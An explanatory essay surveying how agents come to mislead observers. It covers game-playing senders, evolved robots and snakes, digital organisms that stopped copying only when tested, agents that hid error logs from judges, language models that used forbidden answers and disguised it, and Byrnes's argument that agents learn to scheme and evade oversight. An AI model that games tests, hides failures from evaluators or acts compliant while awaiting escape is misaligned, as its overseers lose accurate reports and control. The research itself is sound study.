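The level-0 receiver knows of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two are "threshold" senders: one gains from a deal only if it keeps more than 0.1 of the money, and the other only if it keeps more than 0.5. Both start with offers close to zero and raise them when the receiver refuses. The receiver should refuse a threshold sender's low offers until the offers improve. Refusing achieves nothing with a random sender, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

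A level-1 sender with a threshold can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that it is facing a random sender. The level-1 sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The low offers do little to change the receiver's belief, because a random sender is as likely to produce that series of offers as any other, while a simple threshold sender would have kept repeating its first offer once the receiver had accepted it.

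The receiver updates its beliefs correctly, but only among the senders it can represent, and none of them pretends to be random. It can therefore lose on average even though it reasons well from each signal. In earlier work by Alon and colleagues, a buyer similarly feigned interest in an item it didn't want so that the seller would lower the price of the one it did.

The study measured both the receiver's belief and its reward. Throughout the 12 rounds, the receiver thought it was more likely to be facing a random sender than a threshold sender. Senders with a threshold of 0.1 kept about 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and those with a threshold of 0.5 about 70 per cent more.

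These figures compare the receiver's reward with what it mistakenly expected. The researchers also define a loss relative to a receiver that could see through the sender, but the victim can't calculate this, so they use the shortfall from its expectations instead. The two measures could differ considerably. A random sender offers half the money on average, whereas a sender with a threshold of 0.1 still gains from offering 0.8. A receiver that recognised this sender might have held out for more than half, in which case the shortfall understates its loss from the deception.

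The high first offer is good evidence of intention because it costs the sender money and is worth making only for its effect on the receiver. If the receiver would accept low offers anyway, the sender would do better to start low. The receiver falsely believes that the sender is random, and the sender does not believe this, so the behaviour satisfies the intention-based definition. The sender certainly represents the receiver's belief, because the researchers programmed it to. The experiment shows that planning with a model of a victim's beliefs can produce deception without any reward for deceiving. It does not show whether an agent would learn such a model for itself.

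### A detector for the victim

Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a way to notice that something was wrong, without giving it a deeper model of the sender. They call the result ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph and the planning framework they used. For each kind of sender that it can represent, the receiver makes two checks:

1. **Are the offers typical?** The receiver simulates many series of offers from that kind of sender, compresses each series with the ordinary file-compression program gzip, and sees whether the real offers compress about as well. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to look random.
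2. **Is the reward typical?** The receiver compares its total reward so far with the totals it gets in the simulations.

If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every kind, it concludes that it can't model its opponent and refuses all further offers. This costs the receiver money, but it also takes away the sender's income, and the sender knows in advance that the receiver will do this.

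The level-1 senders still posed as random, but they now had to vary their offers and include enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total reward within bounds. In one setting, this cut the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 took part only when the checks were lenient, because it would have lost too much reward by keeping up the disguise under stricter checks.

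A fairer ratio doesn't mean the receiver earned more, because both sides lose when the receiver ends the game early. The researchers tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two checks. Against the deceptive senders, the receiver's average reward ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round. Compared with having no detector, some combinations hardly reduced the receiver's earnings from the sender with a threshold of 0.1, but others cut them by more than half. No combination was best against both deceptive senders and a genuinely random one.

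The detector misses deception that stays within its limits. A level-1 sender can simulate both the checks and the receiver's beliefs, so it can work out how many low offers it can make before the receiver reacts. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, under which a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A sender could also behave normally until near the end of the game, then betray the receiver when little time is left to retaliate. Short histories are also hard to judge, because the frequencies in a handful of offers can differ widely from the expected ones even when the sender is what it appears to be.

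Stricter checks cause false alarms. If the strictness of the reward check is 0.3, the receiver's total must fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A truly random sender would then fail each check about 60% of the time, and one failure rules it out permanently. A deceiver that knows the limits can stay within them more reliably than a truly random sender. In the simulations, strict settings often ended the game with honest random senders and left the receiver with very little reward.

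The researchers report similar results for a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. Only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other tries to infer it from that player's moves. When the detector goes off, the victim switches to the policy with the best worst-case payoff against the opponent.

An alarm means that the other player doesn't behave like any opponent the victim can represent, which can happen without deception. The victim may have started with the wrong assumptions about how common each kind of opponent is, or the opponent may have made an unusual move by accident. Even an opponent that shares more than expected can set off the alarm. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well each kind of opponent fits the observed behaviour, so that the victim could respond less drastically to a small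 mismatch.

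## When is a misleading behaviour evolved mimicry and not learned deception?

The senders in the money-sharing game work out what the receiver will believe before choosing an offer. Many animals mislead others without reasoning or learning, because natural selection has given them a misleading body or habit. Trained agents are harder to classify, since training by reward, like natural selection, keeps some behaviours and discards others.

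### A harmless snake with a dangerous pattern

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species resembles a harmful one that predators avoid. The naturalist Henry Walter Bates noticed such resemblances among butterflies. According to *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes*, he reasoned that once predators had tried an unpalatable species, they would avoid both it and its palatable mimic.

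In *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes*, Goiran, Shine and Shine (2022) studied the turtle-headed sea snake of New Caledonia, which eats tiny fish eggs and has lost the potent venom of its relatives. About 80 per cent of these snakes are black for life, and about 10 per cent have black and white bands for life. The rest are born with faint grey bands and turn black as they age. The nine dangerously venomous species in the same lagoon all have bands.

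To test whether bands protect a snake, one researcher snorkelled along 50-metre lines, pulling a jointed fishing lure as long as a newborn snake. Another swam behind and counted the predatory fish that followed or seized it. They painted the lures to match three kinds of snake and made ten trips with each.

| Lure | Fish that only followed | Fish that attacked | Trips with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
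| Black | 28 | 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Grey bands | 40 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| Black and white bands | 48 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The fish clearly noticed the banded lures, because they followed them more often than the black ones. They just didn't bite.

If young snakes inherit their pattern, selection can maintain the bands. Banded snakes survive more often and leave more banded young, so the bands persist without any snake choosing them. A black snake can't change its pattern when it meets a grouper. The grouper may have learned to avoid bands or may avoid them from birth, so any learning happens in the target.

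The protection should weaken as banded snakes become common, because a fish that attacks one is then less likely to be bitten. The proportions of the three patterns have stayed stable for 20 years, as we would expect if this is true, but Goiran and colleagues could not test the effect of frequency directly.

Artiga and Paternotte require deception to involve false content, so mimicry doesn't always count as deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, but both taste unpleasant, so a bird that eats one and then avoids the other isn't mistaken about how the second would taste.

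The bands raise the same puzzle as the firefly's flash, because a fish that sees them can correctly conclude that it has met either a venomous snake or a mimic. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis respond with a new account of what signals mean, under which a mimic does mislead its target.

### Robots that light up away from food

Researchers can record the whole history of a misleading signal in evolved robots, whereas nobody observed the sea snakes evolving their bands. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, bred simulated robots that could emit blue light while searching for food.

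Each trial put ten robots in a three-metre square arena for one minute. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Robots could produce blue light without penalty. But only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others to the food could end up with fewer points.

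The controller was a small neural network with ten inputs. Two detected food and poison, and the other eight measured red and blue light in four directions. Each input connected to all three outputs, which set the speeds of the robot's two tracks and switched its blue light on or off. The robot inherited the strengths of these 30 connections and kept them for life. Its only memory was a trace of its last contact with food or poison, and the strength of this trace halved about every 0.7 seconds.

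Two connections are enough for a network like this to produce a misleading signal. Suppose the blue light turns on when its total input is above zero, and it has a connection of strength 0.5 from a red-light input and one of −0.8 from the food sensor. If the red-light reading is 0.6, the total away from the food is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the light is on. At the food, the total is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the light is off.

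The researchers started with random connection strengths and bred 100 colonies for 500 generations, with mutation and recombination. Each colony consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best 20 per cent of robots or all the robots in the best 20 per cent of colonies. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and compared the results with those from colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

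| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Where robots signalled | Food gathering, compared with no blue light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Worse |

Blue light had no built-in meaning for the robots. Clones bred from the best colonies approached it in all 12 runs where it appeared near food and avoided it in seven of the eight where it appeared near poison.

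Unrelated robots bred for individual success lit up away from the food in every run. The other robots still tended to approach the light in 17 of the 20 runs, rather than ignoring or avoiding it. Floreano and colleagues measured this by placing a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary lit one and checking whether it had moved closer after ten steps.

The light may have first become attractive by accident. Early robots lit up at random, but because they gathered at the food, more of the light came from there, and robots that approached it found food sooner. Robots that lit up elsewhere then had less competition at the food and left more offspring. Among clones, whatever a signaller lost by attracting others went to robots with the same genes. Relatedness seems to have a similar effect in living things, since *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports that chemical signalling partly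 broke down in evolving bacteria when relatedness was low.

### Going dark near the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined unrelated robots more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again bred the best individuals for 500 generations in 20 separate runs, this time giving each robot 11 inputs and 33 inherited connection strengths.

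They first tested the proposed accident by making robots emit light at random half the time. After the second generation, there was significantly more blue light near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, the robots were significantly attracted to the light. So robots can give away the location of food without any tendency to signal it.

To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to dimmest in blue light. They then calculated how often the food lay in each. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are these proportions, the information is

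I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p log p.

H is the uncertainty about where the food is, and H_max is its value when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The index is 0 if the light gives no clue and 1 if it gives a perfect one. For example, it would be 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent.

When light emission could evolve, the index rose to about 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell sharply. Robots were attracting competitors to the food, so selection favoured those that turned off their lights there. After generation 52, the robots were much less likely to emit light near food than near poison.

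However, the robots never completely stopped emitting light near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent emitted no light there, but 11.2 per cent emitted it more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near food lost less. The evidence for this is modest, since the correlation between the robots' response to light and the strength of selection averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

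Mutation also helped to keep some robots emitting light near food. When, from generation 250, the researchers cut the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth of their earlier values, light emission near food fell from 12 to 8 per cent of the time. The information in the light didn't fall, because the robots had also become better at staying near the food.

The two experiments suggest different descriptions of much the same behaviour. The first paper calls it deceptive signalling, because robots approached a light that others produced away from the food. The second treats it as suppressing information. The robots were still attracted to blue light, which suggests that the light remained a weak sign of food. If so, the robots were mostly hiding the food and only sometimes drawing others to the wrong place. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that colonies did worse with lights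 than without them, unless the occasional false lead did more harm than the remaining true ones did good.

### Programs that stopped copying themselves

Unlike a sea snake's bands, which are always visible, a robot's light depends on where the robot is. Selection can also produce behaviour that changes under observation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results. One describes Charles Ofria's experiment on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete.

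Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Organisms could also evolve to perform tasks that made their code run faster, so they copied themselves faster. To prevent this from affecting his results, he tried to remove every mutation that improved the rate of copying:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
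2. It measured how fast the mutant copied itself there.
3. It deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent and otherwise returned it to the population.

Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves. They therefore appeared harmless in the test but copied faster outside it.

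Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test, and could then benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing organisms, as they ran, if they would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

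The account gives no counts of organisms or runs, but it describes how each change to the test altered what survived. Halting made a fast copier look like a slow one, and selection kept the behaviour because of that effect. No organism needed to represent the test's purpose or to have experienced failing it.

### When training does the selecting

Training by reward, like evolution, makes behaviour that has succeeded more frequent. But training changes one agent instead of replacing many, so it is reasonable to say that the agent has learned. However, engineers often stop adjusting a network before they put it to use. From then on, its connection strengths are as fixed as those of an evolved robot, and a feint may be only a trained reflex.

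A changing strategy doesn't prove that any individual is learning. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved against each other. Their networks could not learn, so each side adapted to the other only across generations. Predators first chased their prey, and the prey evolved to wait and back away. Later, when the prey raced along the walls, predators evolved to back against a wall and wait, where the prey's sensors detected them too late.

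An investigator has to follow one robot to find out whether its feint is adapted to a particular guard. If it stops feinting after several guards ignore it, or starts feinting more often against a guard that is easy to fool, it has changed within its lifetime. But an inherited rule can produce behaviour that looks learned. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve agents that would learn which foods were poisonous. They shuffled which foods were safe in every generation so that no agent could inherit the answer. Some agents performed very well while ignoring most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, and these agents had inherited a rule to do the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

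Sensitivity to what the target knows is more specific to deception. The light-emitting robots could not usefully have this sensitivity, because none of their inputs showed what another robot had already found. Researchers could test a feinting robot for it by letting one guard, but not another, see the robot's true destination in advance, with controls like those in the experiments on chimpanzees and ravens. Responding to success and failure is not enough to establish deception. The Western hog-nosed snake, which Artiga and Paternotte mention, behaves like a venomous snake to deter a predator and, if that fails, plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. A fixed sequence of two responses could produce this behaviour without any representation of what the predator believes.

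An investigator can also block the usual feint and see whether the robot finds another way to send the guard left, such as opening a door there. Ofria's organisms switched from one way of passing the test to another, but apparently through new mutations, not because any organism saw that its old method would fail. Finding a new method on the first attempt would be much stronger evidence.

Finally, the investigator can remove the reward for the feint and see whether the agent stops feinting. Psychologists call it *extinction* when a learned behaviour fades because it no longer brings a reward. If fish stopped avoiding bands, banded snakes might become rarer, but each one would keep its bands. A robot that is still learning, however, could give up its feint within its own lifetime.

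The table shows what three idealised robots should do. The last predicts the guard's movements from what the guard has seen.

| Robot | The guard stops falling for the feint | The guard already knows the destination | The usual feint is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed reflex | Keeps feinting | Feints | Finds no substitute |
| Learns by trial and error | Stops after enough failures | Feints at first | Tries other moves until one pays |
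| Plans with a model of the guard | Stops once it revises its model | Doesn't feint | Looks for another way to move the guard |

These predictions hold only in situations that training did not cover. If training included informed guards, closed corridors and sceptical guards, a fixed network could contain a suitable response to each and match the planner in every column. A planner with few movements available might also look for a substitute for its feint and find none.

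### Whether the difference matters

The evolved robots are a reason to take these signs seriously. *After 150 years of watching* observes that their functionally deceptive behaviour emerged at a low level of complexity. It concludes that comparisons should be based on how complex or context-independent a deception is, not on whether deception occurs. Similarly, it notes that crows and apes both use sticks as tools, but apes use a much wider range of objects in very different situations. If a robot with a 30-connection network can mislead its neighbours, we learn little about another robot's abilities just from seeing it mislead a guard.

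Distinguishing evolved mimicry from learned deception also matters for choosing a defence. A guard can defeat a fixed reflex by learning to ignore one movement, but a robot that adapts to each guard may simply change its method in response.

Functionalists reply that learning and flexibility describe how a deceiver works and do not affect whether its behaviour is deception. Artiga and Paternotte argue that an evolved trait seems to have a purpose much as an intentional action does, and that biologists already rely on intuitions about human deceit when they identify deception in animals. Krstić adds that if the function of someone's behaviour was to mislead, the victim's error was not an accident, even if the person never intended to mislead.

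An agent whose behaviour evolved may still have internal representations. Floreano and Keller describe robots that evolved to return to a charging area when their batteries were nearly empty. Their networks represented the environment in a way that combined location with battery level, although no robot had learned this. Selection could in principle also produce an agent that represents what its target has seen. Evidence of that representation would then show how the agent works, but not whether the representation evolved or was learned.

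The functional account does need such signs when an agent deceives in a way it has never tried before. Suppose the robot's usual corridor is closed, and for the first time it opens a door on the left to send the guard there. Training cannot have preserved this act for its effect on guards, because the robot had never done it before. A functionalist could say that the act gets its function from the robot's intention, which Artiga and Paternotte allow, or from a general ability to mislead that training had strengthened. Either answer requires evidence that the robot opened the door because of what the guard would do, which its training history alone cannot provide.

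## Could the cause be a badly chosen reward or a mistaken observer?

An agent can mislead people without planning to because of *reward misspecification*, which means that its training rewarded something other than what its designer wanted, such as looking successful. In other cases, the investigator may have mistaken ordinary or random movement for deception.

### The hand that appeared to grasp

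In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's judgements instead of a hand-written reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one failure, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The judges had little information. In the method of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. In the main experiments, people typically answered within three to five seconds. A neural network learns to assign rewards that explain these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the predicted reward. On a flat screen, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it, so judges could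 approve of hovering as readily as grasping. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

OpenAI says that such agents "trick the evaluators". If reward replaces fitness, the hand did deceive them on Searcy and Nowicki's functional definition. The judge saw the pose and gave the approval a real grasp would have deserved, and the agent benefited. This assumes that the pose usually accompanies a grasp, which is true of hands in general but not of the clips from late in training, when the hand mostly hovered. Artiga and Paternotte would ask whether training kept the pose because it misinformed the judges. That is probably why, since a judge who could see the gap between the hand and the object would have given hovering little reward.

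The intention-based definition also seems to apply if the agent knows that its reward comes from a judge. Such an agent hovers to get approval, since any other movement would serve it as well if approval were guaranteed. But an agent that has learned only that a certain pose is rewarded has no judge in its model of the world, so it cannot intend to affect one.

Several further facts would help to decide the matter:

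- **What the judges believed.** They were comparing clips. A judge might prefer a hand near the object to a hand far away without believing that either had hold of it.
- **What the hand could do.** A clumsy hand that stops just short of the object has failed to grasp it, and the camera angle may have hidden the failure by accident.
- **What the hand responded to.** If the camera moves and the agent can detect this, a hand that moves back into the line of sight is tracking the judge's view. A hand that hovers in the old place has learned a position.

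### Rewards from a judge who sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such failures mathematically. They cite the robot hand as an earlier case of judges misreading what they saw. In their model, the agent sees everything, while the judge sees only part and forms a belief about the rest. The judge then prefers whichever course of events seems to have gone better.

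Let *J* be a policy's true average reward and *J*_obs the average reward that the judge believes it earned. If the same events always look the same to the judge, standard training on enough comparisons favours the policy with the highest *J*_obs. For each course of events, the judge's *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent reward exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Lang and colleagues then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

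- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher *J*_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower *J*.

They prove that whenever training picks a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the chosen policy shows at least one of these failures. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is, *J*_obs minus *J*, always equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The chosen policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so its gap must be larger. The judge must therefore overestimate the chosen policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

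For example, suppose an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The judge sees only the log. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, successfully installing CUDA adds 10, and failing to install it subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the judge dislikes hidden failures. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

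When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge considers it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (a total of −5) or stopped after the driver (a total of 1), so the judge's expected total is −2.

| Policy | Total if CUDA installs | True total if it fails | Apparent total if it fails | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

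Hiding errors is worse than the honest policy but looks better to the judge, so training selects it. The judge overestimates the error-hiding policy by 1.5 on average and does not overestimate the honest one, so hiding errors counts as deceptive inflation. The agent hides errors by leaving a gap in a log, without making a false statement.

With these numbers, the agent benefits from hiding errors only if the judge, on seeing a silent log, puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/6. A judge who knew that the agent always hid its failures would recognise every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues note that if the judge knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, the apparent and true averages are equal.

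A judge that is too suspicious causes the other failure. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten and the judge gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.9. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a total of 1, but this leaves a silent log, which the judge now values at −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the judge values it correctly. Training therefore selects the attempt, and the agent tries an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything.

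Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of simulated judges while correctly modelling what those judges could see. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases where standard training had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the judge's choices couldn't be used to infer how much it disliked the suppression.

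Deceptive inflation is a functional notion, since it refers to the judge's beliefs but not the agent's. This makes it easy to calculate, but the definition doesn't distinguish an agent that hides evidence of what it did from one that does less because nobody will notice. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, so an agent that stops early gets credit for work it never attempted.

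A bad reward and learned deception can also occur together. The reward explains why training favoured hovering or silence, but not what the agent learned. The same flawed reward would favour both an agent that has simply learned a rewarded movement and one that works out what the judge will see and plans accordingly.

### Language agents rated on their results

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in three small language models in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They rewarded the models mainly for results and didn't check how the models achieved them. These agents use language, so the figures are only indirect evidence about agents that don't.

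The models worked in three settings. In role-play, a model played a professional who had a goal at odds with the user's or had made a mistake that the user didn't know about, and answered the user's questions. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled which answers were deceptive, and its labels matched those of human raters on 93.3 per cent of 480 samples. In a question-answering task, the models had access to a forbidden source of correct answers, and in a shopping task, they had two restricted tools that made the work easier. The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning.

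| Model | Deceptive role-play answers | Used the forbidden answers | Used them and presented the result as ordinary search | Restricted-tool uses per shopping task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.3% → 93.4% | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.1% → 14.6% | 5.17 → 1.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.9% → 76.7% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 1.52 → 1.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.0% → 30.9% | 0.1% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% | 1.38 → 1.16 |

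Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that training drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in every task. Role-play deception fell in two of the three models, and in Qwen3 8B by more than half. Only the use of forbidden answers rose to nearly 100 per cent, and breaking a rule isn't the same as misleading someone about it. The measure closest to deception rose from almost nothing to between 5 and 15 per cent. That is still evidence that rewarding results can teach concealment, since nobody rewarded the models for disguising where their answers came from.

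### Learning not to be caught

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that punishing misleading behaviour whenever someone notices it will not fix the problem in sufficiently capable agents. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, as almost all rewards in reinforcement learning do. A curiosity reward is an exception, because it depends on something inside the agent.

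Byrnes starts from the fact that a penalty for stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing. No overseer catches everything, so some violations go unpunished and benefit the agent. Over many episodes, the rule "obey unless you can get away with it" always fits the rewards, while "obey" fits them only some of the time. Byrnes expects the agent to learn the first rule even though it is more complicated. Game-playing programs can already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue.

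Byrnes doesn't think that staged opportunities to misbehave, known as *honeypots*, would solve the problem. A prisoner whom the guards catch and punish several times still wants to leave, and would go if a riot left the gates open. He thinks an agent caught in a honeypot would likewise learn which opportunities are traps, but not learn to dislike taking real ones.

From this he concludes that such agents would eventually *scheme*, meaning that they would act cooperatively while looking for a chance to escape control. He is mainly describing a future form of model-based reinforcement learning that can make new plans and carry them out successfully the first time. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find every strategy that would increase reward.

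A robot under imperfect oversight learns to prefer evasion only if it can also predict when its overseers will miss a violation. Suppose a robot gains 2 by taking a forbidden shortcut, loses 10 if a camera records it, and works in a building where 80 per cent of the corridors have cameras. If it can't tell which corridors these are, a shortcut earns it 2 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 on average, so it learns to avoid all shortcuts. If it can recognise the cameras, it does best by taking shortcuts only in corridors without them, which earns it an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per corridor.

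The researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point in the comments on Byrnes's post, writing that an overseer doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit it. Byrnes replied that his claim was about what an agent would want to do if it were sure of success, not about whether it would get the chance. He compared the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely wants to go to space, a wish that is hard to remove even though it is easy to stop the child from going.

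Shah also objected that rewards depend on what an agent did over some limited period, so training should favour sneaky behaviour only if it earns reward within that period. Byrnes answered that planners aren't limited in this way, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. This reply is stronger for agents that plan with a world model than for those that repeat whatever was rewarded before. Third, Shah suggested starting with trustworthy human overseers and using each generation of trustworthy AI assistants to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid counterargument and revised the post, though he still doubts the plan for other reasons.

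Another commenter asked whether the argument also applies to rewards based on the agent's internal state, since an agent might learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity earns the reward. Byrnes partly agreed and said it applies at least to curiosity rewards.

A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a reason to doubt that training would produce one particular motive. Researchers have variously predicted that powerful agents will seek reward itself, follow a mixture of habits suited to different contexts, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An agent with any of these motives could behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one it will have.

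The robot that avoids shortcuts under cameras is a small example of the same ambiguity. Its good behaviour on camera may convince its owners that it obeys everywhere. It may be trying to keep them convinced, or it may just avoid shortcuts with cameras the way it avoids those with wet floors, regardless of what its owners believe.

### Deception that only the investigator sees

Observers can be wrong about what an agent did or why it did it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the second mistake with a system that tosses two coins. One decides whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. This looks like deceit, but the coins are independent, so nothing selected the denial for its effect on anyone.

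A robot could look deceptive in the same way. Suppose one coin flip determines whether it starts left or right, and another determines which exit it uses. In about a quarter of its runs, it will start left and leave on the right. An investigator can expose the coincidence by counting the other runs too. This robot starts left equally often whichever exit it uses, whereas a robot that feints would start left more often before leaving on the right than before leaving on the left.

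Shkolnikov's experiments on two language models show how chance can produce a false answer the model did not favour. He measured each model's preference between a true and a false answer, then let a random selector choose between them. The selector returned the false answer about 53 per cent of the time, although the models had preferred the true one in most cases. Many trained agents also choose their actions partly at random. If a robot's policy gives a left swing a probability of only 0.05, one left swing is weak evidence of what the robot favours.

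Investigators can also credit an agent with a plan it didn't yet have. Shkolnikov asked models to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the number, their answers were spread over all ten options, because they hadn't chosen one before he asked. When he instead gave the models a secret number at the start, they later gave it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If a robot's policy is partly random, an investigator could save the simulation just after the left swing and rerun it many times from there. If the robot leaves by each exit about half the time, it had not settled on the right-hand one when it swung left.

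When researchers report only selected runs, coincidences look like habits. In 200 runs, the coin-tossing robot would produce about 50 apparent feints, enough for a convincing set of clips. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see a similar danger in research on AI scheming, which they compare to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers in those studies relied too much on anecdote, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Researchers can avoid selective reporting by deciding in advance what counts as a feint and reporting how often it occurs in all the runs.

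Projection, in which investigators attribute human motives to the agent, is harder to prevent because the words used to describe behavior often imply motives. Writing that a minnow "baits" a shark assumes that the minnow is trying to lure it, while describing speeds, turns and distances leaves the explanation open.

The intention to deceive may also come from the experiment itself. Shkolnikov compares this to giving someone a misleading script to read aloud, which may deceive the listener even though the reader did not think of the deception. He tested the idea on two models with a simulated trader that has received a secret tip and must report to a manager. The models were told to protect the trader's gains and that a truthful report would forfeit them. Also telling them how to conceal the tip raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in one model and 24 in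 the other.

The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' role-play, where the scenario gave some of the models a goal that conflicted with the user's, and to path planners whose designers reward them for an observer's mistakes. The behaviour can still count as deceit, because Shkolnikov's own definition allows the objective to come from outside the system. But the set-up undermines the stronger claim that the agent came to deceive on its own.

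He then argues that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself, because the training data or the prompt could always have supplied it. This standard may be too strict, since people also get their aims from evolution and upbringing, and we still hold them responsible for their lies.

Shkolnikov still found that, with no money at stake, the models preferred concealment more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 points in one case and 13 in the other. The size of this difference depended heavily on wording, shrinking to 8 points and 1 point when he phrased the questions negatively. Even so, a coin-tossing system would have shown no such difference, because its choices don't depend on what the recipient knows.

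### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares four explanations of a movement that seems to mislead an observer. "Learned deception" means that the agent misleads the observer because it predicts what the observer will do. "Evolved mimicry" means a fixed behaviour, like that of the light-emitting robots. "Misspecified reward" means that the agent has learned a movement that earns reward but doesn't respond to the observer, and "observer error" means that the investigator has mistaken chance or ordinary movement for deception. Where cells in the same row have the same symbol, those explanations predict the same result.

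| What the investigator changes | Learned deception | Evolved mimicry | Misspecified reward | Observer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer can see | Movement adapts to the new view | No change * | No change * | No change * |
| What the observer already knows | Movement stops if the observer knows the truth | No change * | No change * | No change * |
| Whether the outcome is guaranteed | Movement stops if it costs anything | No change * | No change * | No change * |
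| The reward, so that it pays only for the real result, followed by more training | Movement fades if misleading no longer pays † | No change * | Movement fades † | No change * |
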